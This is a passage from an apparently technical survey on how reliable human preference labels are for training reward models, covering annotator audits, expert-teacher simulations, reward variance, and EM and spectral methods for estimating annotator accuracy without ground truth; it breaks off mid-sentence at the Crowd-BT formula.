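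| What the annotators had | Reward model's benchmark average |
|---|---|
| (starting model, before new labels) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and replies only | 71.4 |
| Notes and guidelines as well | 72.1 |
| Full protocol with search and language models | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, the researchers had trained a reward model on each subset and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The notes added 0.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from that variation. The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which is probably too large a gain to come from differences between the subsets.

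The benchmark labels come from other sources, so the annotators' work wasn't tested against their own labels. The sources still overlap somewhat, because one benchmark relies on ratings from GPT-4 and the annotators could consult its successor, GPT-4o. In a separate comparison, data curation by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Language models seem more useful for helping human annotators than for replacing them, at least in the case of the models that the team used.

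A table in the paper's appendix shows how often several labelling methods agree with the team's "gold" labels. It appears to make a similar comparison, but it is easy to misread.

| Who labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

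The first column covers pairs with uncontroversial labels, and the second covers pairs whose labels might be controversial. Most of the objective pairs concern facts, mathematics, code or specialised knowledge. Neither column measures the accuracy of a reward model.

The six-point difference between the second and third rows on objective questions does not isolate the effect of tools. The gold labels came from annotators who had the tools, which puts people without them at a disadvantage. The third row also may not describe human labels. Liu and colleagues present it as evidence for "human-guided LLM curation", which suggests that people supplied the guidance and a language model gave the answer. If so, the rows differ in who answered as well as in whether tools were available. The language model in the last row has a further advantage, because it sees gold labels for similar pairs before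 it answers and can pick up the annotators' conventions from them.

Human curation with language models beats unaided people by six points on objective pairs and by one point on subjective pairs. This makes sense if tools mainly help with checking, since a search engine can settle whether a date is correct but not whether a reply is too chatty. Unaided people also contradicted the gold labels on about a fifth of the objective pairs. The team found that annotators without expertise in a subject sometimes could not tell which reply was better, and that the only practical alternative to paying for experts was then to use language models with tools.

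Liu and colleagues also tested their reward models on an internal set of human judgements. Their 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 81.2% of these and GPT-4o with 74.3%. The model's lead was larger on Arena votes (77.3% to 67.7%), which is some evidence that it didn't lead on the internal set simply by learning the habits of the company's annotators. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the training data came from public collections and may have included other Arena votes.

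### An audit with reward models as the reference

Crowdworkers with few tools and loose instructions produced the labels in HH-RLHF. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, estimated how many of these labels were doubtful. They had no correct answers to check against, so they counted how many of eight reward models that scored well on RewardBench agreed with each label.

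| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| One to three | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| Four to seven | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All eight | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

The paper's headline figure, that more than 25% of the data shows little or no agreement with the committee, is the sum of the first two rows. It measures how often the crowdworkers and the committee's models disagree. Because the models can be wrong, it is not an error rate for the crowdworkers. Liu and colleagues later tested two of the committee's members, ArmoRM and Eurus, on hard questions with known answers, and they scored 60.6% and 60.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. Judging everyday chat replies is easier than that, but the label "gold" still overstates how reliable these models are.

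To check the committee's votes against human judgment, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups in the table and asked three annotators to label all 160. The annotators could also answer that both replies were good or that both were bad, and they had to explain their choices. The more reward models had agreed with the original label, the more often the annotators agreed with it too.

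To find causes, the researchers then looked at the pairs where no reward model supported the original label and most of the annotators also rejected it. They attributed 64% of these to plain mistakes. In one, a user who likes the idea of board games for a date asks what else to do, and the label favours the reply that suggests board games again. The 64% is a share of fewer than 40 pairs that the researchers had already selected for looking wrong, so multiplying it by 7.11% wouldn't give a usable estimate of mistakes in the whole dataset.

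The harmlessness data look worse in the table, but the teachers may not be to blame. The annotators marked many of these pairs as "both are bad", which the original crowdworkers could not do. If both replies tell a user how to do something dangerous, a forced choice between them is close to arbitrary, and a more careful teacher would do no better. Changing the interface might therefore help more than replacing the teachers. When the three annotators disagreed, the researchers attributed only 2% of the cases to mislabelling and most of the rest to differing standards or taste.

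### Specialists in a simulation

A teacher can be reliable on one subject and not on another, so "better teachers" may be the wrong description of what a developer needs. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied this with simulated teachers. Each teacher follows the Boltzmann rule, but with a β that depends on the pair:

β(pair) = exp(−‖b(g(pair) − c)‖²)

g(pair) lists a few features of the two clips, c is the centre of the teacher's field, and b sets how quickly expertise fades with distance from c. β is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far from it, where the teacher is guessing. All the teachers judge by the same true reward function and differ only in which pairs they can apply it to well.

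The researchers used four such teachers and two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. For each pair, they chose either a random teacher or the one with the highest β for that pair, and compared the results. They also varied how they chose the pairs. One rule picked pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, another picked pairs of similar clips, and a hybrid combined the two. The table gives the trained agent's score, out of a possible 1,000, with the standard deviation over five runs.

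| Teacher | Pairs | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The gain from choosing the best teacher is nearly seven times its standard error for walking, but only about 1.7 times for pole balancing. With five runs, the pole-balancing gain could plausibly be due to chance, although Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe the improvement as significant on both tasks.

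The choice of pairs matters because β depends on both clips. If one teacher knows slow walking and another knows fast walking, neither is reliable when a slow clip appears next to a fast one. Pairing similar clips avoids this problem, which choosing the best teacher cannot fix. But two similar clips may teach the reward model very little, and the researchers suggest this explains the drop from 756 to 580 in pole balancing.

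The simulation shows how much perfect assignment of teachers could help, but its design favours assignment. The program that picks the teacher reads each teacher's true β, which no developer knows for real people. The researchers also set the width of the fields so that, for any two nearly identical clips, at least one teacher would be reliable enough to train a near-optimal agent. A real team may have nobody with the expertise to judge some clips.

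The simulated teachers also do unusually little harm outside their fields, because they only guess at random. A person with no medical training who compares two medical answers may consistently prefer the more confident one. Real specialists may also want different things, while the four simulated teachers share one reward function. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that they had to define the fields of expertise by hand and that the tasks are simple. They suggest repeating the experiment with human experts, or with people who each see only part of the information about a task.

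### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better system

The specialist study scored the trained agent, whereas most comparisons of teachers measure only the accuracy of the reward model. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, meaning the system that learns from the reward model's scores.

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness to train language models to answer questions. The language models trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones. Taken at face value, this result suggests that paying for careful labels may not produce a better language model.

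Razin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks outputs. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because it raises the probability of outputs that score above the average for their prompt, and raises it more the further above they are. The reward variance for a prompt measures this spread. It is the average of (r(y) − r̄)² over the outputs y that the language model writes, where r(y) is the score of y and r̄ is the mean score. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore do worse than a less accurate one over a realistic length of training.

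For example, suppose a language model answers a prompt with a poor reply half the time, a good reply 49% of the time and an excellent reply 1% of the time, and that these are truly worth 0, 1 and 2. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, which puts them in the right order. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, which reverses the good and excellent replies. If training adjusts the probability of each reply directly, the first training step raises the average true value about 100 times as much with the second reward model as with the first. Almost all of the early progress comes from replacing poor replies with good ones, which the second reward model rewards strongly. With enough training, the first reward model would give better results, because a language model trained with the second never learns to favour the excellent reply.

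Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example. It would not help a reward model whose scores vary widely across replies the language model never writes but are similar for the replies it does write. Razin and colleagues show that, for the same reason, the best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another.

Over a wider range of quality, higher reward model accuracy tends to go with better training results. Liu and colleagues used four of their reward models, two old and two new, to train two language models. They scored the trained models on four chat benchmarks that use other language models as judges.

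| Reward model | Its own benchmark average | Llama-3.1-8B after training | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older, 8 billion parameters | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27 billion parameters | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, 4 billion parameters | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, 8 billion parameters | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The reward models rank in the same order in all three columns, and training with the weakest one left Llama worse than before. But the gains are not proportional to accuracy. Between the second and third reward models, accuracy rises by 6.6 points and Qwen's score by only 1.2. The new reward models also had an advantage in this test, because the training prompts came from the data pool used to build them. Since the four reward models also differ in size, age and training data, the comparison can't show that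 accuracy itself caused the improvement.

A comparison of teachers should measure reward variance as well as accuracy. The learned gaps between rewards scale with a teacher's β, so halving β cuts the reward variance to a quarter without changing the true accuracy. Careful teachers, who have a higher β, could therefore produce a reward model that trains a language model faster but scores no higher on a test of accuracy.

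## Estimating reliability from agreement between teachers

A developer can't look up a real teacher's β, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman's program could for its simulated teachers. But if several teachers label the same pairs and make their mistakes independently, the developer can work out how accurate each one is just from how often they agree with each other, without knowing the correct answers.

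### Three teachers and no answer key

Suppose three teachers label the same large set of pairs. Teacher 1 is right with probability p1, whichever output is better, and likewise teachers 2 and 3. An error by one teacher on a pair makes an error by another no more likely. Teachers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a12 = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Let m12 be twice this rate minus one. Multiplying out gives

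m12 = (2p1 − 1)(2p2 − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is 0 for a teacher who tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect one. For a teacher with flip rate e it equals 1 − 2e, the factor by which flips shrink small reward gaps. The other two pairs of teachers give equations of the same form. Multiplying m12 by m13 and dividing by m23 cancels everything about teachers 2 and 3:

(2p1 − 1)² = m12·m13 / m23

For example, suppose teachers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, teachers 1 and 3 on 58%, and teachers 2 and 3 on 56%. Then m12 = 0.48, m13 = 0.16 and m23 = 0.12, so (2p1 − 1)² = 0.64 and p1 = 0.9. The same steps give 80% for teacher 2 and 60% for teacher 3. Two teachers would not have been enough, because they would agree on 74% of pairs if one were right 90% of the time and the other 80%, but also if each were right about 85% of the time.

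The square root could also be negative. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 60%, since three people who are usually wrong can agree as often as three who are usually right. Labels alone can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to assume that most of the teachers do better than chance, or know that a particular one does.

A weak teacher also makes the estimates for the others unstable, because the formula divides by a small number. On 100 shared pairs, chance could easily move the agreement between teachers 2 and 3 from 56% to 52%. The formula would then give (2p1 − 1)² = 1.92, which is impossible. Even with 1,000 shared pairs, the standard error of teacher 1's estimated accuracy is about five points. If teacher 3 were right 80% of the time, the standard error would be less than two points.

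### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with a more general version of the problem. They considered patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method allows more than two answers and estimates a full confusion matrix for each observer instead of a single accuracy.

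For comparisons, the unknowns are the true answer to each pair, a confusion matrix for each teacher, and the share of pairs with each true answer. Dawid and Skene look for the matrices and shares that make the observed labels most probable. The matrices could be found by counting if the true answers were known, and the probable answers could be calculated if the matrices were known. The method, called expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between these two calculations.

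It starts with a guess at the answers, usually the majority vote, and derives a first set of matrices from it. In the expectation step, it computes for each pair

probability that the true answer is t ∝ (share of pairs with answer t) × (product, over the teachers who labelled the pair, of the probability that this teacher gives this label when the answer is t)

and scales the results to add up to one. Take the three teachers above, and a pair on which teacher 1 prefers output A while teachers 2 and 3 prefer output B. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the product for A is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 and the product for B is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. A is therefore the better output with probability 0.6, although it lost the vote. With these accuracies teacher 1 should always prevail. Teacher 1 alone is right on 90% of pairs and the majority of the three on only 87.6%.

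In the maximisation step, the method recounts each teacher's matrix, using the probabilities as fractions of a pair. The disputed pair counts as 0.6 of a correct label for teacher 1 and 0.4 of a wrong one. In general, the new probability that a teacher gives label k when the answer is t is

(sum of the probabilities of t over pairs to which the teacher gave label k) / (sum of the probabilities of t over all the teacher's pairs)

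The new share of pairs with answer t is the average probability of t across all pairs. The two steps then repeat until the numbers stop changing. *DawidSkene*, a software implementation from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, uses the same two steps.

The abstract of the 1979 paper describes the procedure as "slow but sure", and it is slow in this example. With unlimited pairs, the three teachers match the majority on 88%, 86% and 70% of them, and the procedure uses these figures as its starting accuracies. They overstate the accuracy of the two weaker teachers, because each teacher's own vote counts towards the majority. If errors are symmetric, the estimates reach 86.5%, 82.8% and 60.3% after four rounds, and take dozens more to get close to the true values of 90%, 80% and 60%.

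Each round of EM makes the labels more probable or leaves their probability unchanged, but EM can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the matrices improves the fit although a very different set would fit better. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, warn that this often happens and that a majority vote can be a bad place to start. When a third of their simulated voters colluded, starting EM from a majority vote sometimes led to rather inaccurate answers.

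The method also needs more than one teacher to label the same pair, which costs money. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), combining labels is hard when each item has three or fewer labels, or when some workers are adversarial. With one label per pair, there is no agreement to measure, and comparing teachers' reliability requires a model that connects different pairs, such as a reward model.

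### The spectral method

Parisi and colleagues avoid the starting guess. They record each answer as +1 or −1 and compute the covariance of every two voters, which is the average product of their answers minus the product of their average answers. If errors are independent given the true answer, they prove that the covariance of voters i and j is

(2πi − 1)(2πj − 1)(1 − b²)

where π is a voter's balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on items whose true answer is +1 and the accuracy on the rest. The imbalance b is the share of items whose true answer is +1 minus the share whose answer is −1. For comparisons it is close to zero if the developer randomises which output appears on the left. With b = 0 and symmetric errors, this is the equation for m12 again.

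Subtracting the averages lets the equation handle teachers who favour one side. The left-leaning teacher described earlier, with accuracies of 95% and 70%, has a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. Three such teachers agree partly because they all lean left. The simple three-teacher formula would give each an accuracy of about 85%, while the covariances give the correct 82.5%.

To use all the teachers at once, the method arranges the covariances in a square table with a row and a column for each teacher. Each entry off the diagonal is the product of a number for the row teacher, a number for the column teacher and a constant shared by all the entries. The diagonal doesn't fit this pattern, because everyone agrees perfectly with themselves, so the method fills it with values deduced from the other entries. The completed table has rank one, and its leading eigenvector, a list with one number per teacher,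 is proportional to 2π − 1. Sorting that list ranks the teachers. The signs in the list could again all be reversed, so Parisi and colleagues too assume that most teachers beat chance.

Parisi and colleagues also use the eigenvector to weight a vote, which they call the spectral meta-learner. It multiplies each answer by the voter's weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. This approximates the expectation step well for voters whose accuracy is near 50%, but it gives very good voters too little weight. The three teachers in the example get weights in the proportions 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so teacher 1 exactly ties with the other two on the disputed pair, whereas the full calculation favoured teacher 1 by 60 to 40. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be suboptimal when one voter is much better than the rest.

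They simulated 100 voters on 600 questions, with balanced accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 80%. The most accurate voter had the largest number in the list in at least 80% of runs, and that voter's number was among the five largest in more than 99%. The weighted vote was significantly more accurate than the majority vote. They also used 33 machine-learning programs as the voters on 17 real datasets. On every dataset, EM's median accuracy was at least as high when it started from the spectral answers as when it started from the majority vote. These voters were programs, though, and each dataset had far more answers per question than is practical for a preference dataset.

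*Crowd-PrefRL* applies the method to reward models. Each time the simulated teachers compare clips of a robot, the spectral vote combines their answers into one label per pair, and the reward model trains on those labels. Across 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 teachers, the spectral labels had fewer errors than majority labels in about 90% of cases, mostly by zero to four percentage points. They also had fewer errors than the best single teacher in nearly all crowds. The advantage over majority labels grew as the teachers' error rates varied more, as one would expect, since a majority vote gives every teacher equal weight, which is right when they are equally reliable.

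The researchers then trained robots with labels from two crowds of 15 teachers. They chose the first crowd because its spectral labels were about four points better than its majority labels. Robots trained on the spectral labels earned more reward than those trained on the majority labels on all three tasks, and on two of them came close to robots trained on perfect labels. The researchers chose the second crowd because the two kinds of label were about equally good, and there the spectral labels had minimal benefit. Each result is the average of six of ten runs, after the researchers dropped the best two and the worst two. The method required every teacher to label every pair, and no humans took part.

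### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues (July 2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's method to people's judgements of chatbot replies. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), turns every teacher's answer into one of three labels (reply A, reply B or a tie) and runs EM with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each teacher. It then labels each pair with the most probable true answer and throws out the pairs labelled as ties.

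A teacher's reliability score is the average of the matrix's three diagonal entries, which are the chances of answering correctly when A is better, when B is better and when the two are equal. Because the score also depends on recognizing ties, a teacher who always finds the better reply but never reports a tie would score (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. On MultiPref, the dataset with expert and crowdworker labels, the average score was 0.646.

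RGPO also weights each pair by how far its reliable teachers agree. Leaving out votes for a tie, it divides the remaining votes in proportion to the teachers' scores. If P is the share for one reply, the entropy

H = −P log₂P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The pair's weight in the loss is ½(tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1), with λ set to 1. This treats contested pairs quite gently. For teachers with equal scores, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote gets 0.59 and an even split gets 0.50. Differences in reliability barely register. If two teachers who score 0.8 disagree with two who score 0.5, the weight is 0.52.

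Huang and colleagues used the labels and weights to train language models with direct preference optimization (DPO) or one of two variants, SimPO and IPO. As baselines, they trained with the same three algorithms on labels that counted every teacher equally, also without ties. They used 10,461 pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2, another dataset with several judgements per reply, and started from two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measured how often the trained models' replies beat those of older GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval 2 gives both a raw win rate and one corrected for length, so with two datasets, two starting models and three scores, each algorithm has 12 comparisons with its baseline.

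| Algorithm | Average change with RGPO | Significant gains | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.4 points | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| IPO | +0.9 points | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| SimPO | +8.3 points | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The averages come from the scores in the paper. Most of the benefit went to SimPO, which had performed very poorly on HelpSteer2. Ordinary SimPO training there cut Llama's raw win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO the raw rate was 25.6%, still below where it started, but the length-corrected rate rose from 30.3% before training to 40.3%. The gains for DPO and IPO are small, and the paper lists only one random seed.

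Huang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, using DPO and Llama on MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Inferred labels only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

The weights don't help without the inferred labels, which account for more than half of the gain on each measure. But the inferred labels change which pairs remain in the training set as well as which reply wins. On MultiPref, ties rise from 12% of pairs under equal voting to 29% under RGPO, so RGPO trains on about a fifth fewer pairs than the baseline. Training time per epoch falls by almost the same fraction, so the smaller training set probably explains all of the efficiency gain that the paper reports.

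The improvement may therefore come from dropping contested pairs, which a developer could do by counting votes. The paper's control experiment doesn't rule this out. It did worse than RGPO, but it removed only the 4% of labels that the teachers had marked as unsure or as guesses. A fairer control would discard as many pairs as RGPO does, starting with those that had the closest votes.

HelpSteer2 poses a further problem because it doesn't identify its teachers. Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the list as a stand-in, which gave them six "annotators". The six had reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70, but one position can hold many people's judgements, so the HelpSteer2 gains, which include the largest in the study, are weak evidence that knowing who is reliable helps. Even on MultiPref, which does identify its teachers, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who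 had labelled very few pairs.

RGPO trains a language model directly, so its results don't show whether a reward model would become more accurate. A developer could still use its estimation step unchanged, because that step finishes before training starts, and put the inferred labels and weights into the Bradley-Terry loss. But this would lose information about the size of reward gaps. A 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote both become a plain win, and a flexible reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening both gaps. The weights don't restore the difference, because they change how much a pair counts when the model can't fit every pair well, but not the gap that would fit that pair best. A developer who needs realistic gaps should keep the individual labels and use the estimated error rates to correct the predicted probability of each one.

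### Teachers who make the same mistakes

Everything so far assumes that teachers make errors independently. Suppose that teacher 1 is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the others, while teachers 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time and always give the same answer, perhaps because one person runs both accounts. Then m23 = 1, and each of them agrees with teacher 1 on 58% of pairs, so m12 = m13 = 0.16. For teacher 1 the formula gives (2p1 − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1, or p1 = 0.58. It gives 100% for each of the other two, so a developer who trusted these estimates would dismiss the only good teacher.

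Much weaker links between teachers also distort the reliability estimates. In the table, teacher 3 copies teacher 2 on some fraction of the pairs and otherwise answers independently, with 60% accuracy throughout.

| Share of pairs copied | Agreement of teachers 2 and 3 | Estimated accuracy of teachers 2 and 3 | Estimated accuracy of teacher 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 60% | 90% |
| 12.5% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
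| 50% | 76% | 86% | 61% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Copying on one pair in eight is enough to hide the difference between the good teacher and the bad ones, and the three agreement rates would still look normal.

Adding a fourth teacher makes shared errors detectable. If all the teachers' errors are independent, m12·m34, m13·m24 and m14·m23 must be equal, since each is the product of the same four factors. If teachers 3 and 4 share errors, m12·m34 is too large, but the same happens if teachers 1 and 2 share errors. The same agreement rates can arise when teachers 1 and 2 are accurate and independent while 3 and 4 are inaccurate and share errors, or when teachers 1 and 2 share errors while 3 and 4 are accurate and independent. The developer therefore needs outside knowledge, such as a few comparisons with known answers, to decide which teachers share errors.

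With many teachers, the spectral method offers some protection against a "cartel", a group whose members all aim at the same target other than the truth and make independent errors around it. Parisi and colleagues prove that a cartel raises the rank of the covariance table, with its diagonal suitably filled in, from one to two. The leading eigenvector gives every cartel member a weight of zero if the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth and the sum of (2π − 1)² is larger for the honest voters than for the cartel. Here π is a voter's accuracy, measured for cartel members against their own target. A majority vote counts cartel members in full. In simulations with a cartel of 20%, the spectral vote was still almost perfect, while the majority vote was much less accurate. Every method failed when the cartel was large enough.

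The condition is stricter than it sounds, because people who follow a simple rule follow it consistently. An honest teacher who is right 75% of the time contributes 0.25 to the honest side, while a cartel member who always matches the cartel's target contributes 1 to the cartel's side. The cartel therefore determines the leading eigenvector once it makes up more than a fifth of the teachers, regardless of how many teachers there are. If the honest teachers are right only 65% of the time, a twelfth is enough.

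Many shared habits correlate with the truth. A group that always prefers the longer reply will be right somewhat more than half the time, so its members keep some weight. For example, if four independent teachers with 90% accuracy, rather than one, join the two identical 60% teachers, an idealised calculation gives each identical teacher 79% of the weight of a good one, when 25% would reflect their accuracy. With ten good teachers, that share falls to 35%.

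*Crowd-PrefRL* also claims that the weights can reveal a minority with a different aim. In its test, 15 teachers judged clips of a simulated hopping robot; 11 wanted it to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the two groups' weights separated at around zero. After 100,000 steps the weights no longer separated, because the robot had learned to move and jump at the same time and the groups had stopped disagreeing about its clips. The pattern was the same with 150 teachers, split 110 to 40. At the earlier stage, an automatic clustering method found two groups, and combining labels within each group gave an error of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

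This is a promising result for two coherent groups, but *Crowd-PrefRL* is meant to distinguish a minority view from noise, and the leading eigenvector can't always do that. Under Parisi and colleagues' theorem, a disciplined cartel with an unrelated target gets a weight of zero, the same as a random guesser. The cartel shows up in the second eigenvector, where its members have large entries and guessers don't. The experiment examined only the leading eigenvector, in a crowd described as containing just the two groups. Parisi and colleagues left identifying cartels to future work. Even a correctly identified minority may not be wrong, since its members may want something different.

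### Hard pairs

Even teachers who work independently tend to make errors on the same pairs when some pairs are harder than others, and this makes them look more accurate than they are. Suppose three teachers are each right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of close ones, in equal numbers, so that each has an overall accuracy of 75%. Suppose also that they err independently on any given pair. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of the easy pairs and 50.5% of the close ones, or 70.5% overall, whereas they would agree on only 62.5% if they were 75% accurate on every pair. From the higher agreement rate, the three-teacher formula gives each of them an accuracy of 82%. The estimate that InstructGPT's teachers were wrong on 16% of pairs also came from an agreement rate, so it is too low if their errors fell mainly on close pairs.

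Giving some teachers harder pairs than others also distorts comparisons between them. A teacher's matrix contains one probability for each combination of true answer and label, whatever the pair, so it can only describe average performance on the pairs that the teacher saw. Suppose two teachers both have β = 1, but one labels only pairs with a utility gap of 3 and the other only pairs with a gap of 0.2. Even if EM recovered every true answer perfectly, it would estimate their accuracies at 95% and 55%, although their skill is identical. Huang and colleagues say their reliability scores account for differences in difficulty because EM estimates the matrices jointly with the true answers, and that a teacher with many ambiguous pairs "will not be unfairly penalized", but the equations don't support this.

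The claim has a little truth to it. When EM's estimate of the answer to a pair is uncertain, a teacher who dissented gets partial credit, so the method penalizes dissent less than marking everyone against the majority would. But the three-way labels can also lower the score of a teacher with many ambiguous pairs, because everyone who picked a side on a pair loses credit if EM labels it a tie.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add the missing term. In their model, called GLAD, the chance that a teacher labels an item correctly is

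1 / (1 + exp(−ability × ease))

where each teacher has one ability and each item one ease, which is always positive. For comparisons this is the Boltzmann rule, with ability in the place of β and ease in the place of the size of the utility gap. A negative ability describes someone who reliably gives the opposite answer, and the method reverses that person's labels. EM again finds the true answers in one step and the other quantities in the next, though the second step has no simple counting formula and needs a numerical search. In 50 runs from different random starting values, the share of correct answers hardly varied. That is reassuring about local optima, but all the starting abilities were positive, so the test did not include starts on the wrong side of the sign ambiguity.

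With real workers, GLAD did better than majority vote on two image tasks. In one, 20 workers judged whether 160 photographs showed a smile of genuine enjoyment, and the judgments of two certified experts served as the correct answers. GLAD matched the experts on 78.1% of the photographs and majority vote on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. Answering "no" every time would have matched them on 64%. In the other task, workers sorted 100 computer-generated figures by sex, and GLAD was significantly more accurate than majority vote with two to eight labels per figure.

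Whitehill and colleagues isolate the benefit of the difficulty term by simulating 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them easy. Everybody labels the easy images correctly. On hard images, good labellers are right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the answers wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but this is almost certainly reversed, because with 48 good labellers majority vote would practically never be wrong. With two good labellers and 48 bad ones, it should be wrong on 10% to 13% of the images, which fits the reported 11.2%.

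On that reading, the simulation shows how leaving out difficulty makes the weights wrong. Averaged over all images, a bad labeller is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%. Weights based on those averages count a good labeller's vote as much as about three bad labellers' votes. It should count as much as about 18 on the hard images, where the votes differ.

In *OpinionRank*, Dawson and Polikar (2021) repeated this simulation with a method that ranks labellers by how often others agree with them, and reported no errors. They used the ratio as printed, so their result isn't comparable with Whitehill and colleagues' figures.

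Their paper also cites a case in which GLAD fails. On the Waterbirds dataset, 53 workers looked at 240 images and said whether each contained a duck. GLAD was right on 60.4% of the images and majority vote on 68.3%. Some of the birds were geese and grebes, and GLAD probably failed because many workers mistook the same species for ducks. In GLAD, as an item's ease falls to zero, the accuracy of any teacher with positive ability falls to 50% but never below. An item that misleads most competent teachers therefore can't be distinguished from one whose correct answer is the opposite. A comparison between a fluent false reply and a clumsy true one could easily mislead teachers in this way.

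Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, 2024) argue that Dawid and Skene's model misses features of real rating data and that this biases whatever is trained on the results. They model each item's difficulty, how sharply it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. Preference datasets may have too few labels per item to estimate all of this. On MultiPref, even GLAD's single ease value for a pair would have to be estimated from four labels. If each teacher has a 75% chance of being right about a pair, all four will still agree about a third of the time. Such a model's estimates for a single pair would therefore depend mostly on its prior assumptions.

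## Estimating reliability together with the reward model

Dawid and Skene's method can't assess a teacher who shares no pairs with anyone else, and in many preference datasets each pair has only one label. A reward model can help assess such teachers because it scores outputs that nobody has compared. Suppose two teachers compare summaries of different sets of articles. A reward model may learn from the first teacher's labels that people prefer summaries without invented facts. It then predicts which summary the second teacher should choose in each pair, and the developer can count how often that teacher chooses it.

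### How the loop works, and how it goes wrong

The developer has to estimate the scores and the teachers' reliability from the same labels. The usual procedure alternates between them:

1. Train a reward model that trusts every teacher equally.
2. Compare each teacher's labels with the model's predictions, and estimate the teacher's reliability from the match.
3. Retrain the reward model, giving more influence to the teachers who matched it.
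4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 can go wrong because it measures the teachers against a model that they trained. Suppose five teachers label a set of pairs in which the longer reply is the worse one. Two teachers judge by quality and three by length, and each follows their own standard 90% of the time. The longer reply gets (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5, or 58%, of the labels, so the first reward model slightly favours it. Measured against that model, the three who judge by length look excellent, and the two who judge by quality seem to be answering backwards. If the method can reverse a teacher's labels, it now reverses the labels of those two. The next reward model then predicts with 90% confidence that the longer reply is better, and it fits every teacher perfectly.

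This happens more slowly if the longer reply is the better one in half of the dataset, because the good teachers agree with everybody else on that half. The first round then lowers the estimated chance that they report the true preference only to about 94%, but later rounds lower it further, until the method ignores their labels. More labels of the same kind would not help, because three consistent teachers would still supply more of the data than two.

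### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave the loop its best-known form. Their model, Crowd-BT, adds one number η to the Bradley-Terry rule for each teacher. Writing σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and Δ for the gap between the scores of i and j, the probability that the teacher prefers i is

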